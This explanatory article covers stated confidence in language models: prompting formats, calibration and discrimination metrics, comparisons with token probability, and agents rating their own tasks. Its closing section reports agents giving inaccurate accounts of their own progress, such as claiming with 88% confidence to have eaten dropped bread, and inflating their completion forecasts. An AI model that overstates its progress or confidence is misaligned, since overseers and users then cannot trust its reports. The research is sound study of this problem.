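# Stated confidence in language models: asking for it, checking it against accuracy, and its effect on user trust

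## What stated confidence is and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones, so users need some other sign of which answers to check. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model, in the prompt (the text it is given), for both an answer and the chance that the answer is right. The model then replies with something like "Canberra, 95%".

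Stated confidence is a model's own expression, in its output, of how likely its answer or work is to be right. It can be a percentage such as 95%, a score out of ten or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Most research papers call it verbalised confidence. Stated confidence given as a number or grade on a fixed scale is a self-rating. That term fits best when an agent (a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools) grades its own work.

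People and software act on these numbers. A company might send every answer below 70% to a human reviewer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that systems that chain several models together can use confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. But the model generates the number as text, the same way it generates the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number is accurate. Checking whether 95% means anything requires collecting many answers with their ratings and comparing the ratings with how often the answers were right.

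### Token probability, agreement and tone

Three other things also go by the name of "confidence", and results about one of them often fail to hold for the others.

Token probability comes from inside the model. A model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product over its tokens:

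```
p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × p(y3 | x, y1, y2) × ...
```

A longer answer has more token probabilities to multiply, which lowers the product, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Either way, the result measures how likely the model was to write those particular words. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observed that a claim with many possible paraphrases can get a low probability for each of them, however certain the claim itself is. A false sentence can also get a high probability if each word follows naturally from the last, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*

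Token probability also depends heavily on what comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

Agreement between repeated answers needs no access to the model's insides. Someone puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how many of the M repeats match the original answer:

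```
agreement = (number of repeats that match the answer) / M
```

If seven out of ten answers match, the score is 0.7. The method requires M extra runs and measures how consistent the model's answers are, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.0.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement and with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations. Across five models, raw stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the other two (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086). *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined three small open models and found one direction in the activations that tracked accuracy and another, nearly at right angles to it, that tracked stated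 confidence. None of these models has more than about 8 billion parameters, so the largest current systems may well behave differently, but these results don't justify substituting one signal for another.

A model's tone also conveys confidence. Users will read "The deadline is Friday" as surer than "I believe it may be Friday". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class hedging, refusal and expressions of doubt as behavioural signals, separate from a rating. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched several hundred thousand chatbot exchanges for such wording, and they likewise treat hedging as a habit of communication, distinct from calibration. A phrase like "highly likely" can also be a rating, when the prompt has asked for a level of confidence and the phrase has been assigned a probability. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used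 a scale running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance" and converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. A "Certainly!" at the start of a reply can't be scored because it has no assigned probability.

### Where the practice came from

Lin and colleagues introduced the term "verbalized probability" in May 2022. They trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, further on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. They paired each question with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. In their illustration, the model answers that the remainder of 23 divided by 4 is 3 and gives its confidence as "Medium".

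The trained model's stated confidence had mixed results on unfamiliar questions. On questions with several correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208?"), its mean squared error was 22.0 on a percentage scale, compared with 37.4 for token probability and 34.1 for a baseline that gave the same number every time. On multiplication and division, its error was 15.5, about the same as the constant baseline's 15.3 and worse than token probability's 10.4.

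Two months later, a team at Anthropic published a similar method. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True". The question was about the answer's correctness, as in later work, but the confidence score still came from token probabilities. These scores were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them.

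In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked models for their confidence without the extra training. ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 each gave a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The team compared this stated confidence with what the paper calls the model's conditional probability. The companies mostly did not release token probabilities, so the team estimated the conditional probability from ten sampled answers, which in effect meant comparing stated confidence with agreement among the samples. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had a calibration error (defined below) of 0.068, against 0.140 for the conditional probability. On science exam questions, its advantage was slight, at 0.234 against 0.256.

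A month later, Xiong and colleagues were more pessimistic. The ratings they collected fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among five answers separated them better. Later studies still disagree about which signal is best, partly because of differences in measurement. In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing only the prompt used to read token probability reversed which signal did better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

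Researchers now routinely ask models for their confidence, but developers don't routinely report calibration results for new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures.

### Calibration and overconfidence

All the usual scores take two inputs for each answer: a stated confidence between 0 and 1, and a mark of 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The marking needs as much care as the confidence rating, because a different marking rule can change the score. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient rule with one that required an exact match, accuracy over 15 of their settings fell from 0.493 to 0.387. Stated confidence was higher than accuracy in all 15, so the gap between them grew even though the ratings stayed the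 same. There is no agreed way to mark essays and other open-ended work.

Take ten answers. The model rates five of them at 90%, and three of those five are right. It rates the other five at 60%, and three of those are right too. (Ten answers are far too few to judge a real model, but anyone can check the sums.)

Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of answers that are right. The model's average stated confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

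Calibration asks for more than a matching average. It is agreement between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. In the standard definition, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a perfectly calibrated system satisfies

```
P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p     for every p from 0 to 1
```

so that of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. In the example the 60% group meets this standard and the 90% group misses it by 30 points. Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns such misses into one number. It sorts the N answers into groups, called bins, by their confidence, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

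```
ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|
```

Here that is 5/10 × |0.60 − 0.90| + 5/10 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.15.

The ECE equals the overconfidence in this example, but the two can differ. Suppose the model lowered every rating by 15 points, to 75% and 45%. Its average confidence would then match its accuracy, so its overconfidence would be zero. The ECE would still be 0.15, because the ratings would be 15 points too high in one group and 15 points too low in the other.

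If both of those groups go into a single wide bin, their errors cancel and the ECE is zero. The choice of bins can therefore change the score, and it varies between papers. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins that hold equal numbers of answers. The choice may matter less in practice than this example suggests. When Kim and Kang replaced their ten-bin ECE with three alternative estimators, the gap between stated confidence and token probability changed by at most 0.027 on average.

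The more serious weakness is that a model can get a perfect ECE with ratings that don't help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model in the example gives 60% for all ten answers, there is one group, its accuracy is 60%, and ECE is 0. Something close to this happened when Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% of them right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, even though its wrong answers had the same rating as its right ones.

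### The Brier score

The Brier score works answer by answer and needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the mark y, and lower is better:

```
Brier score = (1/N) × sum over answers i of (p_i − y_i)²
```

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.85, so the score, which is the average, is 0.285. If all ten answers had been given at 60%, the score would be 0.24.

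The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best strategy is to report the true probability. If an answer has a real chance q of being right and the rating is p, the expected cost is

```
q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
```

and only the first term depends on p. It vanishes when p = q. Shading a rating up or down can never help on average.

Ghosh and colleagues use a way of splitting the score that goes back to weather forecasting. When every answer in a group has the same rating,

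```
Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
```

Reliability is the calibration error with the gaps squared. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each group departs from overall accuracy, so it is large when answers with high ratings and answers with low ratings differ widely in accuracy. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) and depends only on how often the model is right. For the ten answers, reliability − resolution + uncertainty is 0.045 − 0 + 0.24. Resolution is zero because accuracy is 60% in both groups, which means the difference between a 90% and a 60% rating carries no information about whether an answer is right.

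The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores misleading to compare across question sets. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test made of four-choice questions, uses as its baseline a guesser who picks at random and reports 25% confidence. The guesser gets 0.1875, a better score than the 0.24 of a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, because outcomes are easier to predict when 75% of them are failures than when 40% are.

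### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and it is easier to understand than its name. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

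```
AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)
```

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 6 pairs and the lower rating in 6, and the other 12 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5, no better than chance. If every answer is rated 60%, all 24 pairs are ties and the result is again 0.5.

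A contrasting example has the original ratings and the same total of six right answers, but all five answers rated 90% are right and only one of the five rated 60% is.

| Ratings on the ten answers | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five at 90% (3 right), five at 60% (3 right) | 75% | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| All ten at 60% (6 right) | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
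| Five at 90% (5 right), five at 60% (1 right) | 75% | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.92 |

The last row has the worst ECE in the table, and anyone who had to decide which answers to check would want those ratings.

Real signals show the same pattern. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence looked twice as good as agreement by ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but its resolution was half as high (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). The stated confidence ratings had been through a calibration step that moved them towards the overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the calibrated ratings never rose above 0.50. Before calibration, when the prompt asked for a figure from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases.

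Unadjusted ratings have repeatedly shown low discrimination. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, average AUROC over eight question sets ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3 to 0.627 for GPT-4. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5's stated confidence scored 0.548, while agreement among five answers scored 0.927. Those models are now old, but a newer small one did no better. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) reports 0.554 for the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on its token probabilities. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but that figure seems to be based on how many of the samples were correct. Counting correct samples requires the answer key, so the figure doesn't show how well agreement alone would do.

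Researchers disagree about whether to prioritise calibration or discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the ground that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it does not measure whether the ratings match accuracy; adding the same amount to every rating leaves it unchanged. A user who sees "90%" needs calibration, while a reviewer who checks the least confident answers first needs discrimination. Given enough marked answers, a wrong scale is easy to repair by replacing each rating with the accuracy found at that level. In the last row of the table, this turns 90% into 100% and 60% into 20%, which reduces ECE to 0 and leaves AUROC at 0.92. The same method cannot create a useful ranking if the original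 ratings lacked one. In the first row, it turns both ratings into 60%, which gives the second row.

A lower average confidence therefore proves little by itself. From the first row to the second, mean confidence falls by 15 points, the calibration error disappears and the Brier score improves, but the model's ratings are just as uninformative as before about which answers are wrong.

### Trust and reliance

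Trust is a user's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects the AI's output. Reliance doesn't always reflect trust, since a user under time pressure may accept answers from a system they distrust. Biswas and Lin note that conversation records show what users say next but largely not what they privately believe. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so judging it requires knowing which answers were right. It also depends on discrimination, as the ten answers show. A user who accepts all of them acts appropriately six times out of ten. A user who accepts the answers rated 90% and rejects those rated 60% acts appropriately only five times, by accepting three right answers and rejecting two wrong ones. With the ratings in the last row of the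 table, the same policy leads to the appropriate action nine times.

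## Asking a model how sure it is of an answer

Whoever writes the prompt decides on the scale, the moment of asking and the number of answers to rate, and each decision affects the ratings. The simplest format asks for an answer and a percentage together:

```
Answer the question in a few words. Then give the probability
that your answer is right, as a whole number from 0 to 100.
```

Question: {question}

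Answer: <your answer>
Confidence: <number>
```

### A percentage or a shorter scale

A percentage has a fixed meaning, so anyone can score it against outcomes without converting it, but models use few of the 101 values from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, collected confidence ratings from six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

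Small models can be worse. Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B, which gave 97.7% of its answers the top confidence rating but got 57.2% of the trivia questions right. Only about one answer in forty had a lower rating, so nobody could use the ratings to pick out the least confident tenth of its answers. The model's activations contained better information. A probe trained on them at the end of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.837 on the same questions, while the stated ratings were close to chance.

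Clustered ratings also leave few places to set a threshold. In Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, the model Qwen3-32B labelled the sentiment of film reviews using only eight different confidence ratings, and it rated more than half of its labels at exactly 95%. A company might want the labels it accepts without review to be at least 98% accurate. If it rejects the least confident 23.6% of labels, the rest are 97.9% accurate, just short of the target, and the next available threshold rejects 39.7%.

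A shorter scale might discourage models from defaulting to 95 and 100. Dai and Wang tried scales from 0–5 up to 0–100 and used meta-d′, a statistic from the psychology of perception, to measure how well the ratings separated right from wrong answers (higher is better). The 0–5 scale did worst for every model and 0–20 did best, but it improved only modestly on 0–100, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.65 to 1.73 for Llama 4 Maverick.

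There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The study reports that GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of its school mathematics problems, a far smaller share than the much older GPT-4 solved when Xiong and colleagues gave it problems of that kind. The improvement in calibration also depends on how the answers are binned. On the shorter scale, GPT-5.2's ECE on general knowledge fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. A 0–20 scale is worth trying, but someone with a long record of percentages has little reason to switch.

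Asking for confidence on an unusual scale doesn't help. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed near 100 and discrimination got worse for all six models. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave clearly out-of-range ratings 21.2% of the time.

A short scale also needs a stated link to probability if anyone is going to score 14 out of 20 as 70%. Dai and Wang labelled only the two ends. Labelling the middle as well makes the intended reading clearer:

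```
Answer the question. Then rate the chance that your answer is
right from 0 to 20, where 0 means no chance, 10 means an even
chance and 20 means certain.
```

### Weighting the digits

When a model writes "95", it had some probability of writing a different digit in each place. Merdjanovska and colleagues use those probabilities to turn a coarse rating into a finer one:

```
confidence = sum over d of 10d × P(tens digit = d)
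           + sum over d of   d × P(units digit = d)      d = 0 to 9
```

Suppose the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit was 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The weighted rating is 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. If the 9 had probability 0.99 instead, the weighted rating would be 94.4. The plain rating is 95 in both cases, so the weighting separates answers that would otherwise tie.

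The formula approximates by treating the two digits as independent. An exact calculation would need the probabilities of the units digit after every possible tens digit, but a model's interface normally returns probabilities only for the text the model generated. As printed, the formula also cannot represent 100, so it works better with a scale that ends at 99.

Across four classification tasks, the plain ratings took at most 12 different values per task, while the weighted ones took at least 630, which gives a finer choice of thresholds. In the film review example, the company could now reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. But weighting hardly made the ratings more accurate. Average AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE went from 0.235 to 0.234, so the model remained about as overconfident as before.

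The method costs no more than a plain rating, but many commercial services don't return token probabilities. Users of those services can instead run the prompt several times and average the ratings. Averaging four runs worked about as well for deciding which answers to reject, but cost four times as much.

Sparse ratings can also distort comparisons between methods. A common test plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are removed, then measures the area under the curve. If the evaluator draws straight lines between the few thresholds, the method gets credit for thresholds it doesn't have. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods, agreement among four samples ranked first with straight lines (0.808) but last with steps (0.683).

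### Phrases such as "probably"

Words suit a conversation better than numbers do, and a prompt can offer a fixed list:

```
Answer the question. Then choose the phrase that best describes
the chance that your answer is right: almost certain (95%),
likely (75%), about even (50%), unlikely (25%),
almost no chance (5%).
```

When the prompt gives a probability beside each confidence phrase, researchers can score the model's chosen phrase using that number. Without those numbers, or when a model hedges in its own words ("It's probably Canberra"), someone has to convert the wording to a probability afterwards.

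One way to convert a verbal expression of confidence into a number is to use a table of the average probabilities people assign to such phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its table from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions running from "impossible" to "definite". Another way is to show the sentence to a second model and ask how likely the statement is to be true. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick ranked the phrases sensibly this way, with "almost certain" well above "unlikely", although the numbers themselves could still be wrong.

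In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of converting hedged sentences into confidence scores. They collected 10,000 hedged sentences, had five people rate the confidence of each from 0 to 100, and compared each converter's scores with the average human rating. GPT-5-mini had a root-mean-square error of about 20 points with a prompt adapted from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which scores how decisive a sentence sounds, and about 14 points with a more direct prompt. A small model trained on human ratings had an error of about 7 points.

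Even the 7-point figure understates the method's error. Before the test, the team discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for their confidence level, and kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings. This removed much of the disagreement between readers.

Readers disagree about what probability a phrase expresses, which is the main reason the mapping from phrases to numbers is unstable. Tao and colleagues accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% to one reader and 70% to another. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes an early survey in which 23 intelligence officers assigned different numbers to the stock phrases in their own reports. It also cites a study in which German accountants read probability expressions in international standards as lower than American accountants did. Because no phrase has a single correct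 number, changing the conversion table, the judging model or the language can shift the average confidence score even when the tested model's behaviour stays the same.

Phrases can still separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Tao and colleagues told models to hedge when uncertain, then used a model they had trained to convert the hedges to scores. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges had an AUROC of 0.818, against 0.492 for its numerical ratings. For GPT-5, numerical ratings did better, at 0.723 against 0.528 for hedges. Choosing between words and numbers therefore requires testing both on the model that will be used.

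### With the answer or in a second turn

The request for a rating can also come in a separate message, after the model has answered:

```
Question: {question}
Your answer: {answer, copied exactly}

How likely is it that this answer is right?
Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100.
```

Asking for a rating together with the question takes only one call, but it can change the answer. Asking in a second turn takes another call and avoids this, because the model has already answered. Kim and Kang gave the same questions to the same models with two prompts, one asking for an answer and a probability and the other for only a short answer. The two answers differed in wording on 59.5% of questions, though most of those differences were probably harmless. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared accuracy with and without a request for a rating and found a difference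 of less than two percentage points in all four models in its main test.

The closest evidence on how a second turn affects the ratings comes from Kim and Kang, who supplied an answer and let the model write only the probability. When they supplied the model's own answer, its average rating changed by at most 0.022. A real second turn might have a larger effect, because they kept the original prompt and didn't open a new turn. The ratings also depended little on whether the supplied answer was correct. The reference answer was rated only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and the two ratings were identical in 46% of pairs. On questions a model had got wrong, it rated its own wrong answer about as highly as the correct one.

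The spelling of an answer affected confidence more than whether the answer was correct. Many trivia questions have several accepted forms of the answer, and confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form than for the first listed alternative. A program that tidies up an answer before sending it back for rating may therefore change the rating. Confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Kim and Kang cite an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense in which chat models were more confident in their own answers than in the same answers attributed to the user.

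Models do not always judge an answer better when they can read the whole of it first. Wang and colleagues tested the method of Kadavath and colleagues, which measures the probability a model assigns to the word "True" after the answer. On medical exam questions, the method had an AUROC of 0.777 with one Mistral model, compared with 0.666 for a rating stated with the answer. On a broad set of exam questions, it had an AUROC of only 0.535 with a small Qwen model, compared with 0.764 for the stated rating.

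### One answer or a distribution over several

A model that rates a single answer never has to consider what else might be right. Asking for the two best guesses with a probability for each brings in an alternative, but the numbers may not make sense together. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two guesses whose probabilities add up to 110%. Their own prompt asks for a full distribution:

```
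List up to four possible answers to the question, plus "None of
the above". Reason about how likely each one is, then give each a
probability. The probabilities must add up to 1.
```

Question: {question}
```

The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and its probability is the rating. These are the averages for two of the models over three multiple-choice sets, two of them medical:

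| Model and format | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, single rating | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1, two guesses | 0.178 | 0.197 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4.1, distribution | 0.136 | 0.163 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-4B, single rating | 0.425 | 0.426 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-4B, two guesses | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-4B, distribution | 0.202 | 0.247 | 0.670 |

Some of this improvement is close to automatic, because probability given to other answers has to come from the top one, which lowers ratings that were too high. This seems to explain most of the change in Qwen3-4B, whose calibration error halved while its AUROC barely moved. GPT-4.1, however, also became much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which a uniform lowering of the ratings could not have achieved.

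Both special instructions in the prompt help reduce expected calibration error (ECE). Removing "None of the above" raised Qwen3-4B's ECE on open-ended questions from 0.331 to 0.501. Removing the rule that probabilities must add up to 1 raised GPT-4.1's ECE on the multiple-choice sets from 0.136 to 0.223.

The distribution format uses more tokens and can lower ratings that were already about right. On one set of medical questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered with 88% accuracy, it raised the model's ECE from 0.029 to 0.096. On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0% and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues suggest that a worked solution leads to one result, so the model has no natural alternatives to list. The format suits questions with several plausible answers, such as what condition a patient has.

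Probabilities must also obey rules besides adding up to 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that widely used confidence estimates can look well calibrated and still systematically break rules of probability.

### Before or after reasoning

A model generates text in order, so a rating placed before the reasoning can't draw on it. A prompt that puts the reasoning first might read:

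```
Question: {question}

Work through the question. Consider at least one other answer
that could be right, and note anything you are unsure of.
Then finish with:
Answer: <short answer>
Confidence: <whole number from 0 to 100>
```

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how much reasoning DeepSeek R1-32B wrote before answering 270 factual and mathematical questions. If the reasoning ended early, they added "Wait" to make the model continue. The model's confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of it. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

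On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but barely changed accuracy (from 51% to 53%), so better answers can't account for the whole effect. The instructions to keep reassessing confidence while reasoning may have contributed.

Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning text to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers in the text and estimated the probability that DeepSeek would choose each one. A more even spread of probabilities counted as greater uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure separated right from wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own ratings did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

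Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to report, and that its rating summarises the alternatives it has written down. The first claim goes further than the evidence. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they often marked different answers as doubtful. A probe of Gemma 3 4B found plenty of information about correctness in the activations without any written reasoning. Cacioli also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which models computed their confidence while generating the answer and retrieved it when asked. The reader experiment does establish that the reasoning text alone contains most of the useful signal, so a developer who stores the reasoning can estimate confidence without asking for a rating.

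More reasoning doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length mostly gave worse confidence estimates, though their detailed figures are more mixed. With a single rating, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had a lower AUROC than the standard version on four of five question sets, but a lower calibration error on all five. The two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning alone may not explain these differences. Tao and colleagues varied the reasoning effort within one model, GPT-5, and reported that more reasoning improved both its numerical ratings and its hedges. However, the reasoning may use far more tokens than the answer and the rating together, which is a drawback when the rating has to take little compute.

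### Comparing ratings with token probability

Kim and Kang's experiment shows that whether stated confidence or token probability is more accurate can easily change with how the token probability is measured. They tested five open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on four question sets. In all 20 combinations, they kept the answers, stated ratings and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability.

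They first measured token probability after a bare question, and its ECE differed from that of stated confidence by 0.304 on average. Measuring it after the prompt that had originally produced the answers changed that difference by an average of 0.287. For AUROC, the initial difference was 0.145 and the change was 0.189. Switching prompts therefore changed each difference by about as much as its initial size.

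The likely reason is that a reply can begin in many ways. After "What is the capital of Australia?", a model may well start with "The capital of Australia is" or "Great question". Each of these openings takes probability away from a reply that starts with "Canberra", however reliably the model gets the answer right. An instruction to give only a short guess makes those openings unlikely, so the probability of "Canberra" depends more on the choice between Canberra and Sydney. Kim and Kang's results from changing the prompt step by step fit this explanation. Adding the short-answer instruction raised the AUROC of token probability by 0.109, while adding the request for a stated probability changed it by −0.002. Across all the prompt changes, the AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, overtaking that of stated confidence, which stayed at 0.702.

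The effect on ECE was less uniform. Average token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 after the full prompt. This increase brought average token probability closer to accuracy in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of those where it got fewer than half right. Question difficulty therefore partly determined which signal looked better calibrated.

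The shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, and with ratings from 0 to 100. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or reasoning before the answer. Even so, a claim that ratings work better than token probabilities, or the reverse, means little without the full prompt used for each.

### What to keep fixed and record

Ratings collected months apart are comparable only if the method of collecting them has stayed the same. Kim and Kang end with a checklist for comparisons with token probability, and much of it applies to ratings on their own. A usable record contains:

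- the exact model version and the full prompt, including any system prompt and the template that formats the conversation
- the scale, the labels on it, and whether the model rated one answer or several
- whether the rating came before or after the reasoning, the reasoning budget and the sampling settings
- the exact text of the rated answer and, for a second turn, who the prompt said had written it
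- the rule for marking answers right or wrong
- for phrases, the original wording and the version of the table or model that converted it
- the raw reply, the program that extracted the rating, and the share of replies from which it extracted nothing.

When Kim and Kang asked for ratings from 0 to 100, Llama 3 8B left out the required label so often that only 25.9% of its replies were usable. An average over only the usable replies may describe an unusual set of answers, and it can shift when a model update changes only the formatting.

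Storing every rating, not just the average, is also useful because different changes can lower the average by the same amount. The average falls by one point if a fifth of the ratings move from 95 to 90, or if one in fifty moves from 95 to 45. The first change could be a new default rating, while the second could be a group of answers that needs checking.

Minor rewording of the prompt may do little harm. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests confidence methods on prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning, and most methods held steady, according to the abstract listed by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich. Changing the scale, the position of the rating or the model is a bigger step, and worth testing first by running the old and new versions on the same marked questions. The measured difference can then be compared with any later change in the ratings.

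## Asking an agent to rate itself before, during and after a task

An agent that fixes a software bug may read dozens of files, edit several of them and run the tests before it stops. A rating of its work has to cover the whole attempt. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call the quantity P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

```
P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I)
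```

The agent's information, I, grows as it works. Before starting, it has the task description and the existing code, and by the end it also has the finished change. An agent can therefore rate the same task differently at different times without contradicting itself. The rating before the task helps decide whether to start, the rating during it whether to stop early, and the rating afterward whether to accept the result.

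### Why a task is harder to rate than an answer

An agent can be nearly sure of every step in a task and still have poor odds of getting the whole task right. If each step goes right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them go right is 0.98^20, or 67%, for a task with 20 steps, and 36% for one with 50.

Real tasks are more forgiving than this in one way, because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it. But the steps are not independent. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) describes how an agent that invents an argument for a tool gets back a misleading result, which corrupts its later decisions. The result can also raise the agent's confidence at the next step and so hide the error.

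*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 household tasks in a simulator that sometimes interfered, for instance by making the agent drop what it held. In one run, the agent's bread fell to the floor, and the agent saw its empty hand and concluded with 88% confidence that it had eaten the bread. Such mistakes also affected agents' forecasts of the final result. When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 30.6 percentage points on average, while the accuracy of its forecasts fell by 27.3 points.

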